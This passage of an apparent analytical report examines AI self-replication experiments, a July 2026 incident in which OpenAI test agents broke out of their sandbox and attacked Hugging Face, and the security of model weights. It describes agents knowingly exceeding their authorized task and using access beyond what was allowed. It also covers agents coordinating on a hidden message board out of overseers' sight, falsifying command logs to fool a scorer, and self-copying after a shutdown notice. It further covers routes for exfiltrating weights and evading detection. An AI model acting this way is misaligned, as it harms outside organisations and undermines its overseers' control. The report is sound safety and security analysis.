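The paper lists 1,153 runs with ten models and 22 versions of the prompt. The model refused the task in 517 of them, or 45%, and the published success rates leave these refusals out. The table gives the published rates for the first target and, in the last column, recalculated rates that count refusals as failures.

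| Model | Runs | Refusals | Took over the target, refusals excluded | Working copy, refusals excluded | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 9 of 25 (36%) | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 25 of 31 (81%) | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 28 of 48 (58%) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
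| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 36 of 36 (100%) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 37 of 37 (100%) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 35 of 36 (97%) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 45 of 47 (96%) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 77 of 85 (91%) | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 34 of 36 (94%) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT stayed on their developers' servers, and agents using them installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B that the researchers had placed on the attacking machine. The rise in success rate from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, therefore shows that Claude models got better at installing a model on a hacked machine, not that Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic. Air and colleagues tested the closed models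 to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do when they become as capable.

#### Whether to count refusals

Some comparisons between models depend on whether refused runs are counted. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 have the same success rate, 33%, when refusals are excluded, but Qwen3.6-27B is well ahead when they are included, because GPT-5.4 refused more than half of its runs.

The better rate to use depends on who is using the model. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals, as the Financial Times did with Llama 3.3, so the rate without refusals is closer to what they would get. A person using GPT-5.4 through an account has to deal with its refusals but can try again with a different prompt. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models often complied when the prompt described the same task as a competition or a safety evaluation.

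The refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of runs at the first stage of the experiment, none at the second and 78% at the third. The researchers suspected that the name of one of the target servers was causing the model to refuse. If so, the refusals are a weak safeguard because they depend on what a server is called.

#### From one copy to the next

Air and colleagues also tested whether a new copy could attack another machine and copy itself again. In one set of tests, they saved the state of a successful copy and launched it against a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) at the second stage and 6 of 94 (6%) at the third. The third-stage rate falls to 1% if runs in which the model refused are included.

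In one demonstration, the researchers ran the experiment without the saved states. They rented four virtual machines, one each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with a single prompt. The model broke into the American machine and installed a working copy of itself. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, or about 54 minutes per step. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was still running and could have attacked another machine.

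The researchers had prepared the route. Each machine had a suitable GPU, a planted flaw, and a setting that directed the agent to the next target, so the same prompt worked every time. The paper reports one completed chain and gives no failure rate for such chains. If each step had an independent 33% chance of success, only about one chain in 28 would complete all three steps.

The 6% success rate for copies that had to launch the next attack themselves is also uncertain. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, it comes from two successes in 32 runs, which are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 20%. With the other inputs used earlier, that range gives a reproduction number between about 0.9 and 10, where copies multiply if the number is above 1.

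#### How far the targets were from real ones

Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. The planted flaws were simple examples of common types, and the machines had none of the usual defences, such as web application firewalls or intrusion detection software. A real web application rarely exposes a login for the machine it runs on, so an attacker usually needs several more steps to gain access to that machine. The agents also didn't have to search for a machine with a suitable GPU.

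Other features of the experiment lowered the success rates. The researchers did not retrain any of the models for the task. In half of the 30 runs in which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took over the first target, it never started the second agent meant to do the copying. Runs that failed after a second agent had started typically did so because that agent filled its context window or a file transfer took too long. Air and colleagues think a better harness might help. Stronger models have come out since, including Claude Opus 5.5.

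In some successful runs, the agent worked out that Qwen was publicly available and downloaded a fresh copy from Hugging Face instead of copying the weights from the attacking machine. The researchers hadn't suggested this. Agents running on Opus 4.6 did it most often. Defenders who watch only for large files leaving a compromised machine would miss a published model spreading this way.

### Ability and inclination

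In all of these experiments, the agent had instructions to make a copy. The results therefore show whether a model can replicate if it tries, but they don't show whether it would try without being told.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to measure models' inclination to copy themselves. The researchers put 21 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a group of machines. The agents had permission to start more instances of their own service, but their instructions did not mention replication. Each model had ten runs in each of two scenarios.

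In the first scenario, the service was overloaded and the agent had to bring response times back to normal. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both added instances in every run, but Qwen started more than the task required in all ten, while Claude never did. In the second scenario, an automatic process kept shutting down instances, and the agent had to keep the service available. Claude Sonnet 4 started too many in nine of ten runs. By the paper's figures, 14 of the 21 models exceeded the requirement at least once in the first scenario and 11 in the second.

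Zhang and colleagues interpret this as uncontrolled self-replication, triggered in the second scenario by a threat to the agent's survival. But a human engineer would also add instances to an overloaded service, and the instructions set no upper limit. In the second scenario, the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a new, separate deployment of itself, so the task required the behaviour that worried them. The closed models' weights never moved, because each new instance was only a copy of the agent program that sent requests to the developer's servers.

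Some of the finer conclusions rest on very few runs. When the researchers forbade the agents to use or interfere with the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini added instances in two of ten runs. When they also warned it that failure would lead to its shutdown, it did so in three. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to put self-preservation above the rules, but one extra run could easily be chance. According to the paper's table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the ban perfectly but Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding instances in every run, which contradicts the researchers' claim that the Claude models obeyed it perfectly.

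The study is better evidence of careless use of resources than of a wish to escape. Carelessness can still be expensive. Zhang and colleagues mention a misconfigured agent that kept adding instances on a user's cluster indefinitely. Some agents were also confused. One running on GPT-4o tried to expand a service that didn't exist, and one running on Qwen3-8B expanded somebody else's service because its name came first alphabetically.

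Pan and colleagues report a case that looks more like escape. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read a notice that its system would be permanently shut down and replaced. It had instructions to keep the system operating and preserve its ongoing processes during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another server. Nobody had mentioned copying, but an instruction to keep operating through a shutdown comes close to asking for it. The paper presents this as a single case and doesn't report how often the agent behaved this way.

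Models have also sometimes tried to copy their weights in other contrived tests, typically after reading that they were about to be replaced or retrained. By December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, even though they had become much more capable of it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* likewise states that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

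This is reassuring about the models of 2025, but during the RepliBench tests AISI noticed that some models recognised the simulated environment and then refused to continue. A model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested could seem less inclined to replicate than it is.

Air and colleagues expect models' inclination to replicate to grow as companies train agents to pursue goals over longer periods, since an agent that is still running is more likely to finish its task. AISI's results up to 2025 don't support this prediction. The more immediate danger hardly depends on a model's own inclination, since a criminal can tell it to replicate, as the researchers did.

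### Replication by models with almost no other skill

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) shows that replication doesn't require a highly capable model, so a model that can replicate isn't necessarily capable enough to be dangerous. The models in the paper's main experiments have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights. The largest is about a hundred-thousandth the size of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

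These models reproduce without copying their weights. Each has learned to produce a single text, a short computer program that is 1,791 bytes long in the simplest version. When a sandbox runs the program, the program builds a new model with random weights and trains it on the program's own text. The sandbox then gives the new model a fixed opening phrase, the model produces the program, and the cycle starts again. Over three generations of the simplest version, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 texts were exact copies. The rest contained errors, and every error broke the program.

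Such a model can replicate indefinitely and do nothing else. Like the nursery-rhyme model in the first of the four cases, it could spread and do no harm beyond wasting some electricity. Replication alone therefore does not show that a model is dangerous, and the strong reading fails even for a model that makes its own copies.

The models depend heavily on the sandbox, however, which runs the program, supplies the computing power and prompts each new model without giving it network access. Claude Opus 5.5, rather than a tiny model, wrote the first program. When Hintze asked other models for such a program, only five leading models and two open-weight models of around 30 billion weights produced one whose offspring also reproduced. All the small models he ran on his own hardware failed.

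This way of reproducing also works poorly for models with useful capabilities. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, train a successor on text it had generated. After about two days on a rented H200, the successor performed better than chance on standard tests, but its margin over chance was only about a third of its parent's. Copying the weights file is much faster and preserves the model's full performance.

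Because natural selection can't improve exact copies, Hintze also ran 400 populations of tiny models that copied their own weights with small random changes. Their performance on a simple task improved a little and then stalled. Many populations died out as harmful changes accumulated, and twelve stopped changing because a mutation had switched off the part of the program that made the changes. These models are so small that the result may not carry over to large ones, but it doesn't support the idea that copied models would steadily improve by themselves.

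In another of Hintze's experiments, a lineage of tiny replicators evolved a perfect solution to a simple game in 1.25 hours on one GPU. He warns that somebody could instead select such replicators for exploiting a security weakness, and that this is within reach because they need so little compute. They would be dangerous because of what they had learned to exploit, and only if somebody let them out of the sandbox.

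### Copying as against gaining access

Because Air and colleagues recorded each stage of a run, their results show whether agents failed at breaking in or at copying. The success rate is the product of two parts:

chance of a working copy = chance of taking over the machine × chance of installing a copy once in control

Agents running on Opus 4 took over the target in all 36 runs but installed only two working copies, a success rate of about 6%. With Opus 4.6, they took over the target in 35 of 36 runs and installed a working copy in 29 of those 35, or 83%. Almost all of the improvement was in copying. Agents running on GPT-5 had the same weakness as those on Opus 4. They took over 45 machines but didn't get a copy running on any of them.

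Moving a model's weights is easy, but starting a large model on an unfamiliar machine involves matching software versions, finding enough memory and fixing whatever goes wrong. Breaking in seemed easier only because the researchers had planted a simple flaw on every target. On a machine that somebody maintains, breaking in could well be the harder step.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent can take over one well-maintained machine in a thousand. It would produce a working copy in about one attempt in 18,000 with the copying skill of Opus 4, and in about one in 1,200 with that of Opus 4.6. The second rate is fifteen times higher but still low. Perfect copying would raise it by only about another fifth. Any further large increase would have to come from getting into more machines, and experiments with planted flaws can't measure how likely that is.

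A company that uses an agent to manage its servers gives it a login, much as the researchers did in Shanghai. Such an agent wouldn't need to break in, which is the hardest step in the real world, and the experiments suggest that it could probably manage the rest. Whether it could copy itself would then depend mainly on whether the login lets it read its own weights and whether it can reach a machine with enough free GPUs.

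## Harm done by AI agents whose weights were not copied

An agent that already runs on a company's servers can do harm without copying itself. The best-documented example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, of which OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators all published accounts. They show how far a developer can lose containment of a model even when its weights are not copied.

### What the July agents were meant to reach, and what they reached

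OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. It could install tools from Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, to measure the models' full hacking ability.

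Some of the exercises were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score. They found that they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory, which they all shared, and that they could also reach the internet through it.

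Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

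The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also took over a program somebody was running on Modal, a cloud service, and used it as a base for the attack.

The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. According to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the hacking exercises. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models that people download from the site.

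Nothing in these accounts suggests that any weights left OpenAI. The agents took passwords, source code and datasets. OpenAI does not explicitly say it ruled out a copy, but it reports that by 23 July it had locked down the weights of the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, and that it later moved them to restricted storage. The agents also had no obvious use for a copy elsewhere, since they were trying to pass a test running at OpenAI.

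### Who stopped the attack

OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but the attack was over before the company knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them, but could not establish what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

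There had been earlier warnings, which OpenAI's two reports describe.

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or see its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
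| 5 July | Artifactory had failed, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and linked them to the break-in on 20 July |

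The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack, on OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. One agent solved its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

About eleven and a half days had passed since agents regained internet access on 8 July, so most of the delay came from not noticing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. But OpenAI had no such monitors running on these tests,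 so even an imperfect one might have helped.

Shutting everything down also took a while. A company can end a run on its own hardware once it knows the run exists. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and four days later found and shut down another version from the same family.

### Capability or a badly built environment

The agents' abilities and OpenAI's setup both contributed to the Hugging Face attack. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's systems, which a much weaker model could not have done. OpenAI had also connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service that could reach the internet, left its monitors off, and included exercises that may have had no solution.

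A third cause was the behavior that the main model, an internal OpenAI research model, had learned in training. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent, and the training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

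After the incident, OpenAI ran a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. According to the preliminary results, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the harness and instructions that the company uses in its public products, so a capable model doesn't attack other systems in every setting. But the harness and instructions are not part of the weights, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without them, much as OpenAI did in July.

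Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. A malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests, but the extent of the harm also depended on the models' capability, since a model that could not hack would have done little harm in the same environment.

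By late August, AISI had also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues cite it as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. An agent can do this only if it recognises that it can communicate through a shared service and the testers have left that service open to it. The cause was therefore partly capability and partly the environment, as with the Hugging Face attack.

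### Whether "rogue" is the right word

People who object to calling the agents rogue point out that OpenAI gave them a hacking task, removed the usual safeguards and trained them not to give up. They think the agents were doing their job too zealously. A July Fortune article said that the models did not know they were hacking and were just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it behaved somewhat cautiously.

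The records that Wijk and colleagues published a month later support part of this. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the investigators found no larger goal behind the attack. They had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified 97 as interested in the program that would score them, and 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

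But many of the agents knew they were exceeding their task. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another considered the attack malicious and refused to take part. Others had doubts but went ahead. One of them paused because the attack was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

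Some of the agents' cooperation also can't be explained by each agent pursuing only its assigned task. Agents with little chance of passing volunteered for experiments that could make them fail but might teach the others something useful. In one case, the agents decided that a volunteer should go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning it would have no way to recover its own exercise. Wijk and colleagues found that volunteers often reasoned about helping the other agents, and that the agents recruiting them sometimes pressured them heavily.

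The attack did not help the agents pass. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scoring program would also check how they obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had, without attacking Hugging Face.

"Rogue" is therefore a fairer description of the agents if it means only that they knowingly broke the limits of their task, not that they wanted freedom or had turned against OpenAI. The distinction affects what to fix, because a better sandbox would have made the attack harder, but an agent that treats limits as obstacles will look for flaws in that sandbox too.

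The word can also distract from the company's responsibility. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compares the incident with the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, which had already reported the break-in to the police, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent may matter to a court, but the attack would have done the same damage if OpenAI had ordered it.

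### Agents inside AI companies

Before July, METR had judged that internal agents at four leading companies could plausibly start a small, hidden rogue deployment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* adds that the agents could not make one robust enough to survive a serious effort to find and remove it. METR also found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

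The July attack fits this assessment only roughly. OpenAI's researchers had started the agents, so they were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, though what they did together was hidden from the people responsible for them. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days, a larger operation than METR's word "small" suggests. But the group was fragile. It lost its main coordinators in a single night, and Wijk and colleagues describe no plan for surviving a determined attempt to shut it down.

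An internal agent can have much more hardware than an escaped copy. A copy of a trillion-weight model needs at least fourteen H100s, which somebody has to buy, rent or hijack. OpenAI supplied the hardware for the July agents, and heavy use looked normal because the company had asked for long and difficult tests. The records give an idea of the scale, since Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free credits in six days just to have AI agents analyse about 1,300 transcripts.

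An internal agent may also have better access than an outside copy because it starts inside a company's network, close to passwords, source code and other models, and doesn't have to find a way in. It might even influence its successors, since companies sometimes use one model to generate training data for another. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the July model had been used this way.

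OpenAI's main advantage is that it owns the machines. Once it understood what was happening, it could stop the tests, rebuild the affected cluster and lock away the main model's weights. A developer that has lost a copy has no such remedies, even if the copy has the same skills and targets, and this difference is central to the middle reading.

However, an off switch helps only if somebody knows to use it and the agents have not interfered with it. For most of July, OpenAI was little better able to stop its agents than a developer that had lost a copy. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Agents had also falsified records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The falsifications were small, obvious tests aimed at fooling the scoring program rather than people, but they are an early form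 of the faked logs that Karnofsky imagined.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its reports but could not rule them out. If companies increasingly need models to monitor their models, a shared tendency to overlook or excuse bad behaviour could delay the decision to shut a model down.

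### What an agent has to carry with it

Some AI agents could survive a shutdown without copying their weights. Suppose an agent's aims, memories and working methods are written down in a prompt and a folder of notes. If the agent copies these to another machine, installs a free harness there and pays for access to a model, something much like the original agent will start up again. Some writers on AI safety call an agent that spreads this way a personality self-replicator.

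If the prompt and notes that an agent copies to a new machine take up one megabyte, they are about a million times smaller than the weights of a trillion-weight model stored at 8 bits per weight. Security measures that screen for enormous files leaving a data centre would not detect the transfer. The new machine needs no GPU, because the weights stay on the provider's servers and the model runs there.

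The July incident shows, on a small scale, how notes can outlast the agent that wrote them. The agent that founded the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer took over the research and then directed hundreds of other agents. Agents also backed up their notes on the board, because resetting their sandbox could return their own memory to an earlier state.

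On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model, which had not taken part in the original work, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. The new model could continue the work because it was skilled enough to use those keys and code.

OpenAI erased the first message board when it rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, but agents had created another within three days. The model they ran on had been in training while the earlier boards existed, and OpenAI believes that the training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. Erasing the board deleted the agents' notes but did not change the model's weights, so the habit remained.

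What an agent has to copy therefore depends on what makes it dangerous. A text file of notes may be enough if the danger comes from a list of stolen passwords or a half-finished plan. If it comes from exceptional hacking skill, the notes are much less useful without a similarly skilled model to read them. Moving to a different model might also change the agent's behaviour, since the new model could misread the notes or refuse to act on them, as a few agents refused to join the July attack.

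A personality self-replicator also has to pay for its model and get past the provider's identity checks. The provider can read the agent's requests and close its account, but an agent that has kept its notes elsewhere can open an account with a competitor. Stopping it may therefore require several companies to recognise the same agent and share what they know. The agent could also switch to an open-weight model, if one is good enough for its purposes and it can find the hardware, and then no model provider could cut it off.

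## What securing the weights prevents and what it leaves open

A large model's weights are much harder to move unnoticed than an agent's notes, which are small enough to slip out of almost any network. Few people need access to the weights, which also makes them easier to protect. Security can therefore lower q, the chance in the formula above that a copy gets out, but how much depends on who is trying to get the weights.

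### Five levels of security

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each security level (SL) describes a system that would probably stop attackers in one class and those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
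|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets indiscriminately | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
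| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that protect the weights while the model runs, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states make a top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

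RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen passwords, undermining the login system, and bypassing it, for instance through a less secure copy on another server. The other five cover attacks specific to AI systems, eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and attacks through people, such as bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate. RAND found real-world examples of the vast majority of the 38.

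Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. If a company faces five independent kinds of attack, each with a 5% chance of succeeding in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Ruling out one kind lowers this only to about 19%.

RAND estimates that eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond criminals and disgruntled employees but feasible for states, which helps explain the large step from SL3 to SL4. States can also reuse tools they developed for other operations, so an attack may cost them far less than it would somebody starting from nothing.

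The levels are expert judgements, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels. Opinions on the upper levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

#### Where the companies stand

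The Financial Times report mentioned earlier, the most recent assessment, put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article from earlier that year, also placed the frontier companies at roughly SL3. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might be starting on SL4, and some were much further behind. She co-leads a task force of about 40 people that is trying to make SL5 available to American AI companies.

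None of these is a published audit, and Thiergart called hers an informal estimate. They suggest some progress over a year and a half, but all three imply that a determined state could probably steal the weights.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 4, mentions more than 100 new security controls meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some employees. Anthropic did not claim that the controls would stop a state that singled it out, or an employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Its "Level 3" is therefore narrower than RAND's SL3, which makes no such exception for insiders.

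Requiring a second person's approval makes theft harder even for these employees. Anybody at Anthropic who needs access to the weights must get that approval, log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, the chance of at least one thief is nearly two-thirds, but the chance of at least two is only about 26%, and those two would still have to find each other. The requirement would help less if a thief could talk an honest colleague into approving the request.

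### Why the size of the file helps the defender

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, a control it considers more unusual. A thief who sends the file at full speed causes a surge in traffic that security systems can detect and block, and sending it slowly creates more chances of being caught. In May 2025, Anthropic called the limits preliminary. It expected eventually to make them so low that even an intruder deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before somebody noticed.

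The time a transfer takes is:

seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

The trillion-weight model discussed earlier takes up 1,050 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits per weight. A thief could move it in about 2.3 hours at 1 gigabit a second, or 9.7 days at 10 megabits a second. Under a cap of 10 GB a day, it would take 105 days. Anthropic has not published its own limits, so these rates are only illustrations.

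A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights first. The table uses the published sizes of the compressed versions of Mistral Large 4. For 2-bit compression, it uses the smallest file.

| Bits per weight | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 2.3 hours | 9.7 days | 105 days |
| 4 | 610 GB | 1.4 hours | 5.6 days | 61 days |
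| 2 | 302 GB | 40 minutes | 2.8 days | 30 days |
| 1 | 233 GB | 31 minutes | 2.2 days | 23 days |

Compressing the weights before stealing them makes the copy somewhat less capable. The thief also has to do it inside the developer's network, where it takes computing power and might attract attention. Even so, a developer setting a cap on outbound data should base it on the smallest version worth stealing, which may be less than a quarter of the size of the original.

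The difference matters because the cap only gives defenders time to notice the transfer. Suppose they have a 5% chance of noticing it each day. They would miss a 105-day transfer about 0.5% of the time (0.95^105) and a 23-day transfer about 31% of the time. If they have no real chance of noticing, the cap achieves little. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for about 14 months, long enough to move the full 8-bit file four times at 10 GB a day.

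The same cap protects smaller models much less. Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 13.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, so a thief could move a closed model of that size in a day and a half. If developers make smaller models more capable, this defence will weaken unless they also lower the cap.

#### The argument over limits

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting the output of systems that hold weights. Some considered it extremely useful and thought companies could do it without much trouble for legitimate users. Others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

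A cap of 10 GB a day on data leaving a company's systems might be disruptive. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 10 GB is about 2.5 billion tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, that many tokens would sell for $125,000 a day, or about $46 million a year. A leading AI company sells far more than that, so it would have to set separate caps for different parts of its system or exempt customers' answers. If it exempted answers, a thief might try to hide pieces of the weights in what looked like answers.

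A computer that only stores weights or trains a new model has no customers to serve, so a strict cap on its network traffic might inconvenience few people. Such a cap doesn't stop somebody from walking out with the weights on a portable drive, which is one reason RAND's SL4 prohibits devices near the machines that hold them.

### Who may use the model, and for what

Someone who only wants to use a model may not need to steal its weights. Access control determines who can send requests to the model, which safeguards apply to those requests, and what an agent running on the model can reach. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' safety policies treat weight security separately from restrictions on how people use a model.

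In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, looked for requests that involved hacking, biology or chemistry, or that showed signs of distillation, and passed those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards for Claude Mythos 5, which was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the hacking safeguards on.

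The company kept this arrangement in September. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that the new versions again shared one model and that only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

Stealing Fable's weights would be the same as stealing Mythos's, because the classifiers are not part of the weights. The release's safeguards are therefore effective only if the weights stay secure and the classifiers work. In more than 1,000 hours, outside testers found no universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards), but Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

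Anthropic later suspended access to both models and then restored it, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

#### Unauthorised use without theft

People can gain unauthorized access to a model without taking its weights, as happened in April 2026. Anthropic had announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release and offered to about 40 companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it on the day of the announcement.

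A group of users gained access to Anthropic's model Mythos by guessing where it was, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member had access through work for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group combined this with information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the training company Mercor. The group had used Mythos regularly since then, though apparently not for cyberattacks, and could still reach it when Bloomberg published its report.

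The reports describe people using the model, and none mentions a copy of the weights, although the headline says the users "leaked" it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* nevertheless calls the incident a breach of Anthropic's systems. By Anthropic's account, the failure was at a supplier, one of the routes on RAND's list.

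David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that such an incident was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. This reasoning is plausible, because if 2,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of sharing their access, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. He also concluded that China must already have broken in, but his only evidence was that an online forum had managed it.

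The developer can end such use by closing an account or changing a password, but only after finding out about it, and in this case it found out because somebody told a journalist.

#### What an agent may reach

Limits on outgoing data would have done little to stop the July break-out, since passwords and commands contain very little data. Preventing a repeat depends more on restricting which networks and passwords agents can use. Thiergart argues that companies should treat AI systems as a new kind of insider threat, one that may act in ways human employees never have.

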